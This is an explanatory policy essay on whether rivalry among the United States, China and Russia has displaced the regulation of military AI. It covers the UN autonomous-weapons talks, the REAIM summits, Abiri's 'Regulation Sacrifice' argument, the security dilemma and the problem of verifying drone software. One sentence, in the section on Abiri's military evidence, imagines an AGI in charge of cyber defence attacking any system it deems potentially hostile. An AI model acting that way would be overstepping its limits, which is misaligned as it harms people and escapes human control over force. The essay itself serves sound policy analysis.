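# Has competition between the United States, China and Russia displaced the regulation of military AI?

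## What military AI is and what displacement would mean

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to choosing targets and guiding weapons. The governments of the United States, China and Russia each say that leading in AI matters to their military power, and they compete for that lead. No treaty deals specifically with military AI. The rivalry may have displaced regulation, but that claim must be made more exact before anyone can check it, because the rivalry can only have displaced rules that someone was otherwise going to make.

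### Advice, recognition and attack

Militaries use much of their AI for tasks that don't involve weapons, such as forecasting when truck engines will fail. The controversial uses are closer to combat.

Decision support software gives a person advice. The Israeli army's Gospel system, for example, analyzes surveillance data and recommends buildings to strike, and an officer decides whether to strike them. Target recognition software has the narrower job of finding and labeling objects in camera or radar data. The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017 to do this with drone video, which analysts had until then searched by eye. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In automatic mode, for example, the Phalanx gun on US warships detects an incoming missile by radar, computes whether it threatens the ship, and fires, all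 faster than a sailor could. Phalanx entered service around 1980, so a weapon can be autonomous with very little modern AI.

The categories of military AI overlap. Software that labels a vehicle for an analyst can also label it for a missile, and the only difference is that in the second case no person reviews the label before the strike.

### Kinds of regulation

A binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that join it. A political commitment is a public pledge that creates no legal duty, so a state that breaks one risks at most its reputation. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, accepts Maas's judgement that the vast majority of new global norms on AI are non-binding. Chesterman does not think this has to be bad, since human rights norms also began with commitments that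 many states joined and that required little of them.

International humanitarian law, the older body of law that governs conduct in war, also applies to military AI. It requires armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions in attack, whatever technology their weapons contain. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires the protocol's parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires similar reviews.

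National policy consists of the rules a government imposes on its own forces. The best-known example is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Companies that build AI models also set terms of use for their customers, including armies. Chesterman mentions the public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Pentagon not to use Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. A safety commitment is any promise by a state or company to test an AI system, limit it or keep it under human control, whether or not the promise is legally enforceable.

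These rules differ in who can undo them. A state that wants to leave a treaty has to notify the other parties, but a defence ministry can rewrite its own directive without asking any other government, and a company can change its terms when the next contract comes up. If the rivalry does weaken rules, national policy and company terms would be the easiest to weaken.

### Where states negotiate

International talks on military AI began with autonomous weapons. A UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium on them in 2013. A year later, Chesterman recounts, the subject reached the forum where it has been discussed ever since.

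That forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. It has 128 member countries, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the CCW body that has discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS in UN documents) since 2017. It drafts text and makes recommendations, and the parties to the CCW decide what to do with them. The GGE also works by consensus, so a single delegation can hold up its text.

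The First Committee is the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Every member state has a vote and resolutions pass by majority, so no single state can block one. The resolutions do not bind states.

Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of intergovernmental summits that began in The Hague in 2023 and covers military AI well beyond weapons. Each state chooses whether to endorse a summit's declaration, so no state can block the others from making a pledge.

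A vote in 2023 shows how much the procedure matters. The First Committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons over Russia's opposition, by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. China abstained and the United States voted in favour. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and write a report, and it required nothing of Russia. Russia and the United States both wanted the main work to stay in the GGE. The Russian delegate called it the sole ideal forum, and the American delegate opposed any parallel process that would undermine it. The GGE works by consensus, so either country can block a decision there. The absence of a treaty therefore shows that at least one party to the CCW has withheld its consent, but it doesn't show why.

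### Why most proposed law concerns autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) deals with weapons, and its parties have asked its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to consider only autonomous ones. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a September 2026 side event that also covered military AI beyond weapons, but it was outside the formal sessions.

The other part lies in the law, which addresses people. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the group has since replaced, states that humanitarian law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". An officer who approves a strike recommended by the Gospel owes civilians the same care as an officer working from a paper map. The software may lead the officer to trust it too readily, which is a serious worry, but a person still judges the specific target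 at the time of the strike. With an autonomous weapon, a person judges a type of target and an area earlier, at activation, and nobody checks the particular target before the weapon hits it.

An autonomous weapon may strike something that is no longer a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may still be struck after it goes back to carrying civilians. The ICRC would therefore confine these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. Both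 rules would go beyond existing humanitarian law, and neither would make much sense for a program that only gives advice.

Most proposals also require human control, meaning human judgement over the use of force, but states disagree on how much control to require and how to word it. The December 2025 draft listed measures such as limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation and the number of attacks, and having a way to deactivate the weapon in time. Russia accepts human control as a principle but wants each state to choose its own forms of control, as its delegate said in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

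Even agreeing on a definition took years. In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still called the lack of an agreed meaning a critical gap. On 4 September the GGE adopted a wording by consensus. It covers weapons and technological components that operate together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by the person operating the system. According to another automatic transcript from the United Nations, the GGE's chair told delegates that the wording does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function, and that the group had considered such proposals but not adopted them. On this reading, what matters is what a system can do, so the Phalanx would seem to qualify because it was built to stop missiles but can also shoot down a crewed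 aircraft.

It is unclear how much the wording covers. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), questions the chair's assurance that it means the same as earlier drafts, which referred to "functionally integrated" components. Under the earlier language, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have stayed outside the definition, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new language, a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of a weapon just because it can send data to one, and a state might then have to put it through an Article 36 review. Decision support and target recognition could therefore come under a rule on autonomous weapons without a deliberate decision to include them.

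The wording is not currently binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the express understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. In November 2026, the parties to the CCW put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### The tests of loss, timing and cause

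Displacement means that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia caused a rule, or a negotiation already under way, to be lost or weakened. Anyone claiming displacement has to show what was lost or weakened, when it happened, and that the rivalry caused it. People who argue about military AI often don't show the cause.

The test of loss is met if somebody dropped or weakened a rule in force or a negotiation with real prospects. In a forum that works by consensus, even a proposal with a hundred supporters has poor prospects if Washington or Moscow has said for years that it will refuse. Drafts can also lose provisions before they become law. The limit to objects that are military by nature appeared in earlier GGE drafts but not in the one on which the ICRC commented in August 2026. That is a loss, though a smaller one than the repeal of a rule that soldiers had to obey. Rivalry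 may also stop a government from ever proposing a rule, which this test would miss because there is then nothing to lose. Such prevention is not displacement, but it could still be part of the reason why no treaty exists.

The timing test is whether the loss followed a rise in the rivalry. It is hard to apply because the rivalry has no single measure. Military budgets, weapons tests, export controls and official doctrine can all serve, but they need not move together, so an observer who picks the measure after seeing the loss will nearly always find a match. Unchanged positions are also evidence. The Russian delegate told the First Committee in 2023 that international law fully applies to autonomous weapons and needs no adapting, and in September 2026 told the parties to the CCW that Russia's position remained unchanged. If the rivalry grew between those dates, its growth cannot explain an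 objection Russia already held in 2023, though an earlier stage of the rivalry might.

The rivalry caused the loss of regulation only if that loss would not have happened anyway. Chesterman observes that the more capable states are of deploying autonomous weapons, the less willing they have tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments. The rivalry would produce that pattern, but so would a reluctance among well-equipped armies to give up a useful weapon, even if they had no rival.

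A hypothetical case shows how much the tests' results can differ. A defence ministry requires an independent panel to review every autonomous weapon before troops receive it. In March, a rival state demonstrates a swarm of drones that pick their own targets. In June, the ministry repeals the requirement, and the minister mentions the drones in the speech announcing the repeal.

The case passes the test of loss unless the ministry has moved the same duty into another regulation. It also passes the test of timing, with three months between the display and the repeal. But if the rival unveils a new weapon every six months, any repeal will come within six months of a display, so the timing is weak evidence that the display led to the repeal.

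Suppose a January memo turns up showing that the ministry had already decided to abolish the panel, because it had a two-year backlog and manufacturers had complained. The minister mentioned the swarm in the speech, but it did not affect the decision. There was therefore no displacement, even though the loss and the timing are the same as before. If the files show instead that the ministry renewed the panel's mandate in February, and that in April its staff estimated the reviews would delay an answer to the swarm by fourteen months, the rivalry becomes by far the best explanation. In an awkward middle case, probably a common one, the ministry planned in January to abolish the panel in three years' time, and the swarm brought the date forward to June. The country then lost about two and a half years of reviews because of the rivalry, but it would have lost the rule anyway.

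In any of these versions, the minister's words are weak evidence of why the change was made. The arms race frame, which describes AI development as a contest that one state must win, is a convenient justification for a change that somebody wanted for other reasons. A minister may also keep quiet about a rival that did prompt the change, because the rival's progress is embarrassing. Dated drafts and internal estimates are better evidence where they exist. Where they don't, it can help to check whether another country with the same backlog and the same complaints from manufacturers, but no rival with a swarm, kept its panel.

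## The view that rivalry has displaced regulation

Some scholars and policy analysts believe that the rivalry has already deprived the world of AI rules it needed. The fullest argument for this view is Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, writes mostly about civilian AI, so only some of the argument applies to military AI.

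### The Regulation Sacrifice

Abiri argues that politicians and companies have increasingly framed AI development as an arms race since 2022. On this view, if national survival depends on winning, a rule that slows a domestic developer helps the enemy. Under the resulting policy, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", a government gives up safety oversight now so that it can win the race and then write the rules from a position of strength. Defenders of this policy have to believe that each month gained adds more to national security than oversight would.

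Abiri describes how talk of rivalry has moved from speeches into policy in the United States. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, calling its requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban, which never became law, warned that the country would lose to China without it. OpenAI told the government that state laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override them.

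Framing AI as a rivalry does not always lead to deregulation, however. As Abiri notes, Democrats have argued that well-designed guardrails would strengthen American leadership, and Anthropic mentioned China's progress while asking the government to build up its ability to assess powerful models.

Abiri finds a weaker version of the pattern in China. When Chinese regulators finished their rules for generative AI in July 2023, they dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and its unrealistic demand for accurate output. They kept security assessments, the registration of algorithms and political controls on content. Abiri acknowledges that he has to infer the regulators' motives from speeches and successive drafts, because Beijing's deliberations are closed.

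The same reasoning makes governments wary of international limits, which might restrain them more than their rivals. The United States rejects global caps on advanced models, arguing that authoritarian states would ignore them, and China opposes any framework that might hold back its progress. According to Abiri, this leaves only statements of principle. He considers the agreement to meet again the only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of a 2023 summit in Britain.

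This international step is the weakest in his account. It does not pass the test of loss, because he names no stronger draft or negotiation that the rivalry weakened. Weak pledges may also be an early stage, as Chesterman's comparison with human rights suggests.

### The three assumptions

Abiri then asks whether the sacrifice could work even on its own terms. It could do so only if three assumptions all held.

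One claim is that faster development through deregulation would produce a lasting lead. Abiri disputes this with figures from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of different models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and its companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. Developers publish their models, researchers change employers, and the cost of running a model fell about 280-fold in two years.

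Another assumption is that regulation slows developers enough to matter. Abiri points to regulators that became faster. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, and a British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut the time to authorization by 40%. These cases show that regulators can speed up, but a government that believes it is in a race wants to know how much regulation slows developers compared with no regulation at all. Abiri also cites the roughly six months that Baidu's chatbot ERNIE waited for a Chinese security assessment as evidence that China regulates too. But six months is a long delay in a field where, by his own figures, most of a lead can disappear in thirteen months.

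The last assumption is that winning the race makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of haste. Abiri expects disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, which labelling and liability rules could limit. Within about three years, he expects AI that helps small groups make biological weapons, and later perhaps artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people in strategically important kinds of thinking. He argues that in each period deregulation removes the tools a government would need to respond.

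If Abiri is right about all three, he has shown that the sacrifice is a mistake, but not that the rivalry caused it. He says the sacrifice is popular because companies want freedom from oversight, politicians like simple stories, and people tend to see more conflict than there is. Companies would want that freedom even if their country had no rival.

### From civilian AI to weapons

Nearly all of this evidence concerns AI in general. The Chinese rules cover only products offered to the public, and the Bletchley Declaration is about the risks of the most advanced models. Abiri does not discuss the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

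Abiri's military evidence is much thinner. He cites a 2023 speech in which China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI might change how wars are fought and urged states not to use it to seek "military hegemony". He mentions that Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. He imagines an AGI in charge of cyber defence that attacks any system it classifies as potentially hostile. He also writes that autonomous systems in Project Maven and in Chinese programmes already make targeting decisions faster than people can verify them, but the article he cites on Maven describes operators using it to identify targets.

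His answer on durable leads applies only partly to military power, because anyone can download an open model, but an army also needs factories and experience. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) says four things will decide military power in an age of AI and drones: manufacturing capacity, AI infrastructure, training data, and the ability to organize and deploy them. He notes that China makes far more drones than the United States but has little combat data because it has not fought a war since 1979. Leads in manufacturing or combat data could last for years.

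Regulation can slow a weapon's use as well as its delivery. Testing before delivery delays a weapon much as licensing delays a chatbot, and a more efficient regulator might shorten that delay. But a rule that an officer must approve every shot adds seconds during combat, and a more efficient regulator can't make the officer faster. Those seconds could matter if, as Ferguson argues, only AI-enabled defences could counter an attack by 10,000 AI-enabled drones. Limits on the types of target or the area of an operation would slow a weapon less. If the rivalry is weakening human control, states are therefore likely to drop approval of individual shots before they drop limits on targets and areas.

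If anything, the argument about net security seems stronger for armies. A weapon that misidentifies its target may kill the soldiers who launched it, so commanders have reason to insist on testing whatever their rivals do.

### How talk of a race can start one

Abiri deliberately leaves aside whether the race is real. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, addresses that question in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote and endorse this passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

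Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China's leadership had not made AGI a national target and that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted it was imminent. In their account, the leadership mainly wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy would rely less on cheap exports, and the race to AGI was between American companies. China's five-year plan, published in March 2026, cautiously mentions exploring paths to general AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), whose author has also written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

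Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the AI race between the United States and China a dangerous fiction, partly because it could come true. American officials who believe in the race restrict chip exports and remove rules at home. The restrictions and the speeches about the race give more influence to Chinese officials who want their country to move faster. China then speeds up, which seems to prove the Americans right.

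A little evidence supports the Chinese half of this loop. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai at the time. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant in one meeting said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, and it does not show that Beijing gave up a rule.

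The loop can occur even if the race is real. Ó hÉigeartaigh and a colleague, Cave, had written about the risks of race rhetoric in 2018. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) drew on their work to argue that a race makes precautions less likely, whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

"Fiction" poorly describes the competition in military AI, though. Georgetown University researchers analysed thousands of procurement requests that the Chinese military had issued since 2022. They found that it was prototyping AI to pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and to identify and strike targets, according to Kyle Volpi Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (2026). Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke dispute that China is sprinting towards AGI, not that the two countries compete. Even without such a sprint, China could be building autonomous weapons as fast as it can.

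### The security dilemma

Two states can also end up in a race neither wanted, even if no one exaggerates. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and Robert Jervis gave a well-known account of it in 1978. One state takes a step to defend itself. Its rival can't be sure the step is defensive and responds in kind, which leaves the first state less secure than before.

Suppose a navy fits its ships with automatic guns that shoot down drones. Its neighbour was relying on drones to deter an attack from the sea, and now sees a fleet that could attack at less risk. So the neighbour buys larger swarms that choose their own targets, which jamming their radio links won't stop. The navy's crews are too slow to deal with the swarms, so the navy drops its requirement that an officer confirm each shot. Both countries acted defensively, but they now have less human control over their weapons.

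Paul Scharre criticizes the arms race label and thinks "security dilemma" fits AI much better. The distinction matters partly because the arms race frame implies that one side must win, while both sides in a security dilemma might prefer mutual restraint if each could be confident that the other was complying.

Rendall and colleagues argue that the prospect of superintelligence could make the dilemma intense. Governments can't count AI as they can planes and missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Each side may cut safety work to save time because it fears that the other is about to pull ahead. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly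 loosened its controls on chip exports. But China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, writing about US–China relations more broadly, likewise warns that talk of a race adds to a cycle of mistrust.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that a large American lead would be good for safety because the United States could use part of it to make its systems safe and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that China might start a war to prevent such a lead, and that a government with a lead might not use it for safety. The disagreement depends largely on whether the leading country could feel secure enough to slow down. It probably couldn't if Abiri is right that leads in AI last only months.

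### What the rivalry may have cost

Volpi Hiebert, a political risk analyst, argues that rivalry has displaced regulation of military AI specifically, and accuses both the United States and China of abandoning initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes. The main example is the REAIM summits, where China endorsed the declaration in 2023 but not the one in 2024. The United States endorsed the 2024 text, which more than 60 countries supported, but refused the next one in February 2026, when only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed. Volpi Hiebert also cites a January 2026 memo in which the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to eliminate "bureaucratic barriers" to the use of AI.

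The fall in support for the REAIM texts is a loss, though only of political commitments, and its cause is less clear. Between the two summits, the United States replaced a president who had supported such pledges with one who, according to Abiri, threatened to leave international AI agreements. That change of government might explain why the United States refused to support the later text, even if the rivalry had not changed.

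Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Volpi Hiebert quotes, sees a different risk, which is that negotiations over limits will lose touch with what armies are doing as they adopt AI faster and faster. A treaty might then arrive too late to affect weapons that soldiers already rely on.

### Prevention, erosion and pretext

People who say the rivalry has displaced regulation often conflate three claims that lead to different predictions: that the rivalry prevents new rules, that it erodes old ones, and that it serves as a pretext for removing rules that somebody already disliked.

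If the rivalry prevents new rules, governments can be expected to refuse limits because a rival might keep what they give up. They would be more willing to accept a limit that binds the rival equally and that inspectors can verify, and less willing to accept limits as the rivalry grows. Countries outside the rivalry would sign agreements more readily. A government that refuses limits in the same way whether tensions are low or high, or that rejects a reciprocal limit it could verify, probably has some other reason.

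If competition is eroding the rules on military AI, dates and internal estimates should show it, as in the example of the ministry and the drone swarm. We would expect officials to drop the rules that cause the most delay first and to keep those that make weapons more reliable. If they also drop rules that cause no delay, the case that competition is responsible is weaker.

Competition with China is more likely to be a pretext for repealing a rule when the main advocates of the repeal are the people who gain from it, and when they bring up China whatever the subject. Transformer reports that OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including to support looser copyright limits on training data. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would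 let China take the lead. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, describes similar arguments against antitrust and privacy rules.

Officials have also used the race to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to beat China. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, had the same goal but wanted to spread American technology as widely as possible, and preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips. Governments may be using the race as an excuse for what they already want to do, though two administrations could also sincerely disagree about how to win.

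It is hardest to tell whether rivalry eroded a rule or was only a pretext for removing it when a lobbyist persuades an honest official. The lobbyist may care only about lighter regulation, but if the official repeals the rule out of real fear of China and would otherwise have kept it, the rivalry still caused the repeal. Lobbying records can show who wanted the rule gone, but the cause depends on why the official agreed.

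## The view that other obstacles explain the missing rules

Military AI might lack rules even if the United States, China and Russia got on better. Armies find the technology useful, outsiders can't easily check what software a weapon runs, and any party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can block a new protocol. If obstacles like these are enough to prevent a treaty, the rivalry has displaced little, because a treaty was never likely.

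### Is there an arms race?

One argument for this view is that the rivalry is milder than politicians claim. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which two or more states of roughly equal strength raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, which can reach 20 or 25%. Other scholars draw the line elsewhere, but most also look for an unusually rapid build-up, like the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War.

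Scharre accepted that the United States and China were close competitors, but he thought military spending on AI was far too low to count as an arms race. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. He also thought the word "arms" was misleading, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and an army can adopt it without being in a race.

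In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $75 billion for drones and defences against them, as part of a $1.5 trillion request that was 42% larger than that year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Most of the drone money, $54.6 billion, was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received only $225.9 million the year before. That 240-fold increase exaggerates the real growth. A Pentagon official told the military news site Task & Purpose that the request brings the buying, training and maintenance for all unmanned systems under one office. By a fairer comparison from ExecutiveGov, which covers government contracting, spending on drones and counter-drone technology would triple.

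A tripling is far above Wallace's threshold, and so is a 42% increase in the whole budget. But these are requested amounts, and most of the autonomy money depended on a separate budget bill, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Some of the money would also buy drones that people fly, so the total can't be compared directly with the 2020 estimate for AI. Wallace's definition also requires that a rival be spending faster too, and that the rivalry be the reason. One country's budget can't show either.

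American deployments have been slower than the budgets suggest. In 2023 the Pentagon promised vast numbers of cheap drones to counter China under its new Replicator programme. By 2025 the programme was struggling and Congress was complaining about stalled progress, and late that year the Pentagon moved it into the new autonomy office, according to Defense One (2026). Ukraine, by contrast, already uses autonomous weapons against Russia. Chesterman notes that many governments have quietly tolerated this because they sympathize with Ukraine. Scharre's argument from low spending is out of date for the United States, but nobody has shown that there is an arms race in Wallace's sense.

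Scharre still worried that competition would lead armies to rush AI into service before testing it properly. One of his examples, however, suggests that armies can weaken their own safeguards without pressure from a rival. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

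### Why inspection is dangerous

Weapons are expensive, so even states that are not racing might want to limit them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom do so because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. A team that visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns where the radar is, how thick the walls are and how many guards are on duty. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

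Their model has two states, which can be called the host and the inspector. In each period the host can start a secret weapons programme at a cost of *k*, and the programme succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed straight away, the inspector detects it with probability τ. An agreement saves both sides the cost of arming and fighting, and *S* is the most that the inspector can offer the host out of this saving. *G* is how much better off the host would be with the new weapons than if the inspector caught and punished it. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to later periods, the host has no reason to cheat if

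[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward the host can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose the programme costs 1, has a 20% chance of success and would be worth 30, and the reward for compliance is worth 10. The inspector then needs at least a 37.5% chance of detecting the programme. If the programme's chance of success rises to 30% and nothing else changes, the inspector needs about 71%, so a rival has to watch a state more closely when that state can arm faster.

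An agreement requires enough openness to deter the host from cheating. But as the inspector learns more, attacking the host becomes more attractive, and beyond some point the inspector would rather use the information than keep the agreement. The host foresees this and won't open up that far. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the host will allow, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one. If inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, the two states in the model could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

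The 1920s and 1930s offer a good test, because the same countries negotiated over several kinds of weapon in the same years. They limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and nobody needed inspectors. The same governments never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have told which it was making. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it didn't want France to find out. The naval limits held until the mid-1930s, when Japan refused to renew them.

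### Two identical drones

Two drones could have the same camera, chip, radio and warhead but different software. One drone's software finds a vehicle and waits for an operator to approve the strike, while the other's attacks without waiting. If a treaty banned drones that attack without approval, a country would want to know whether a neighbouring rival was complying.

Satellite images can show how many drones a country has, but not what software they run. Even telling a military drone from a civilian one can be hard. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 kinds of weapon technology by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely the technology is used in armies and the economy. States almost never managed to limit technologies that were widely used and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this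 combination the "dead zone" and place drones and cyber weapons in it.

Inspectors have dealt with lookalike weapons before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts how experts built a detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. The two drones, however, emit nothing that would reveal which software they run.

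The inspectors would therefore have to examine the software itself. They would probably learn what the drone identifies as a tank and how it handles jamming, and the neighbour's rival could then work out how to defeat it, including which decoys would fool it. The inspection would also prove little, because the neighbour could install the banned software on every drone as soon as the inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that installing software is far quicker than building missiles or enrichment plants. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the software raises the minimum level of openness and lowers the maximum.

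Scharre and Lamberth suggest several ways around the problem. States could monitor software continuously or build the restriction into hardware, perhaps with a chip that won't release a weapon without an operator's signed command, though the rival would then have to trust the chip. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that inspected states should be able to check exactly what information leaves their facilities. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he mentions a method that reduces leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that such methods would work against a hostile government.

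Another option is to ban something visible. Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because a missile is easier to see than the warhead inside it. States could likewise ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Inspectors would then not have to tell autonomous drones from piloted ones, but armies would lose the drones that soldiers fly themselves.

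States could also regulate behaviour, such as how close an uncrewed warship may come to other vessels. That would work at sea, where other crews can watch, but not for small drones, because a witness to a strike can't tell whether an operator approved it. Scharre and Lamberth's remaining suggestion is to control the chips and data centres that AI depends on. This would work better for the largest models than for software that recognizes vehicles, which needs much less computing power. For small drones, a ban on the whole class is therefore the only one of these limits that outsiders could check with existing methods, and it is probably the one armies would like least.

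### Useful weapons, vague terms and vetoes

Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to limit it. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and again in 1139, but crossbows were in widespread use by the end of the twelfth century. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than poison gas, but states have given up gas far more readily because it is less useful to them. An autonomous drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio is useful to almost any army, whoever that army is fighting.

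Governments also don't like giving up a new weapon before they know what it can do, and they can't easily write rules for it until then. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but overlooked gas released from canisters. Germany used that loophole in the First World War.

Military AI in general is hard to define. Soldiers can understand "no gas", but Scharre and Lamberth compare "no AI" to a promise in the late nineteenth century to fight without industrialization, which would have left unclear whether an army could still travel by train. The GGE's wording of September 2026 narrows the subject to weapons, but a rule also has to specify what a state may do with them. Many of the proposals would allow autonomous weapons only against some targets, in some areas and for a limited time. Rules of that kind have a poor record. States tried to limit what submarines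 and bombers could attack without banning them, and gave up those limits during the world wars.

AI also comes largely from civilian companies. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues that these companies work for profit and that the leading ones are not building weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between AI companies and arms manufacturers, so the second point needs some qualification. Still, governments led the development of nuclear weapons but do not lead that of AI, so a treaty on AI would have to restrain many more organizations, and governments would worry about harming their own industries.

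The CCW's consensus rule is another obstacle. Scharre and Lamberth call the CCW extremely weak because its members water down every agreement until the most reluctant one accepts it. In November 2026, the members could not even agree on what kind of agreement to negotiate.

Chesterman adds that major changes to international institutions usually follow a crisis. Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second, and the gas attacks at Ypres did much to create the modern taboo on chemical weapons. AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale. If Chesterman is right, one would expect no treaty at this stage, with or without a rivalry.

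### Rules that rivals made

The Cold War shows that hostility alone doesn't prevent rules. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty didn't cover underground tests, which seismologists could not always distinguish from earthquakes. Banning those would have required inspections, and Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three a year while Washington wanted seven. Relations between the two countries were equally bad for every kind of test, so hostility doesn't explain why they banned only the tests they could detect from a distance.

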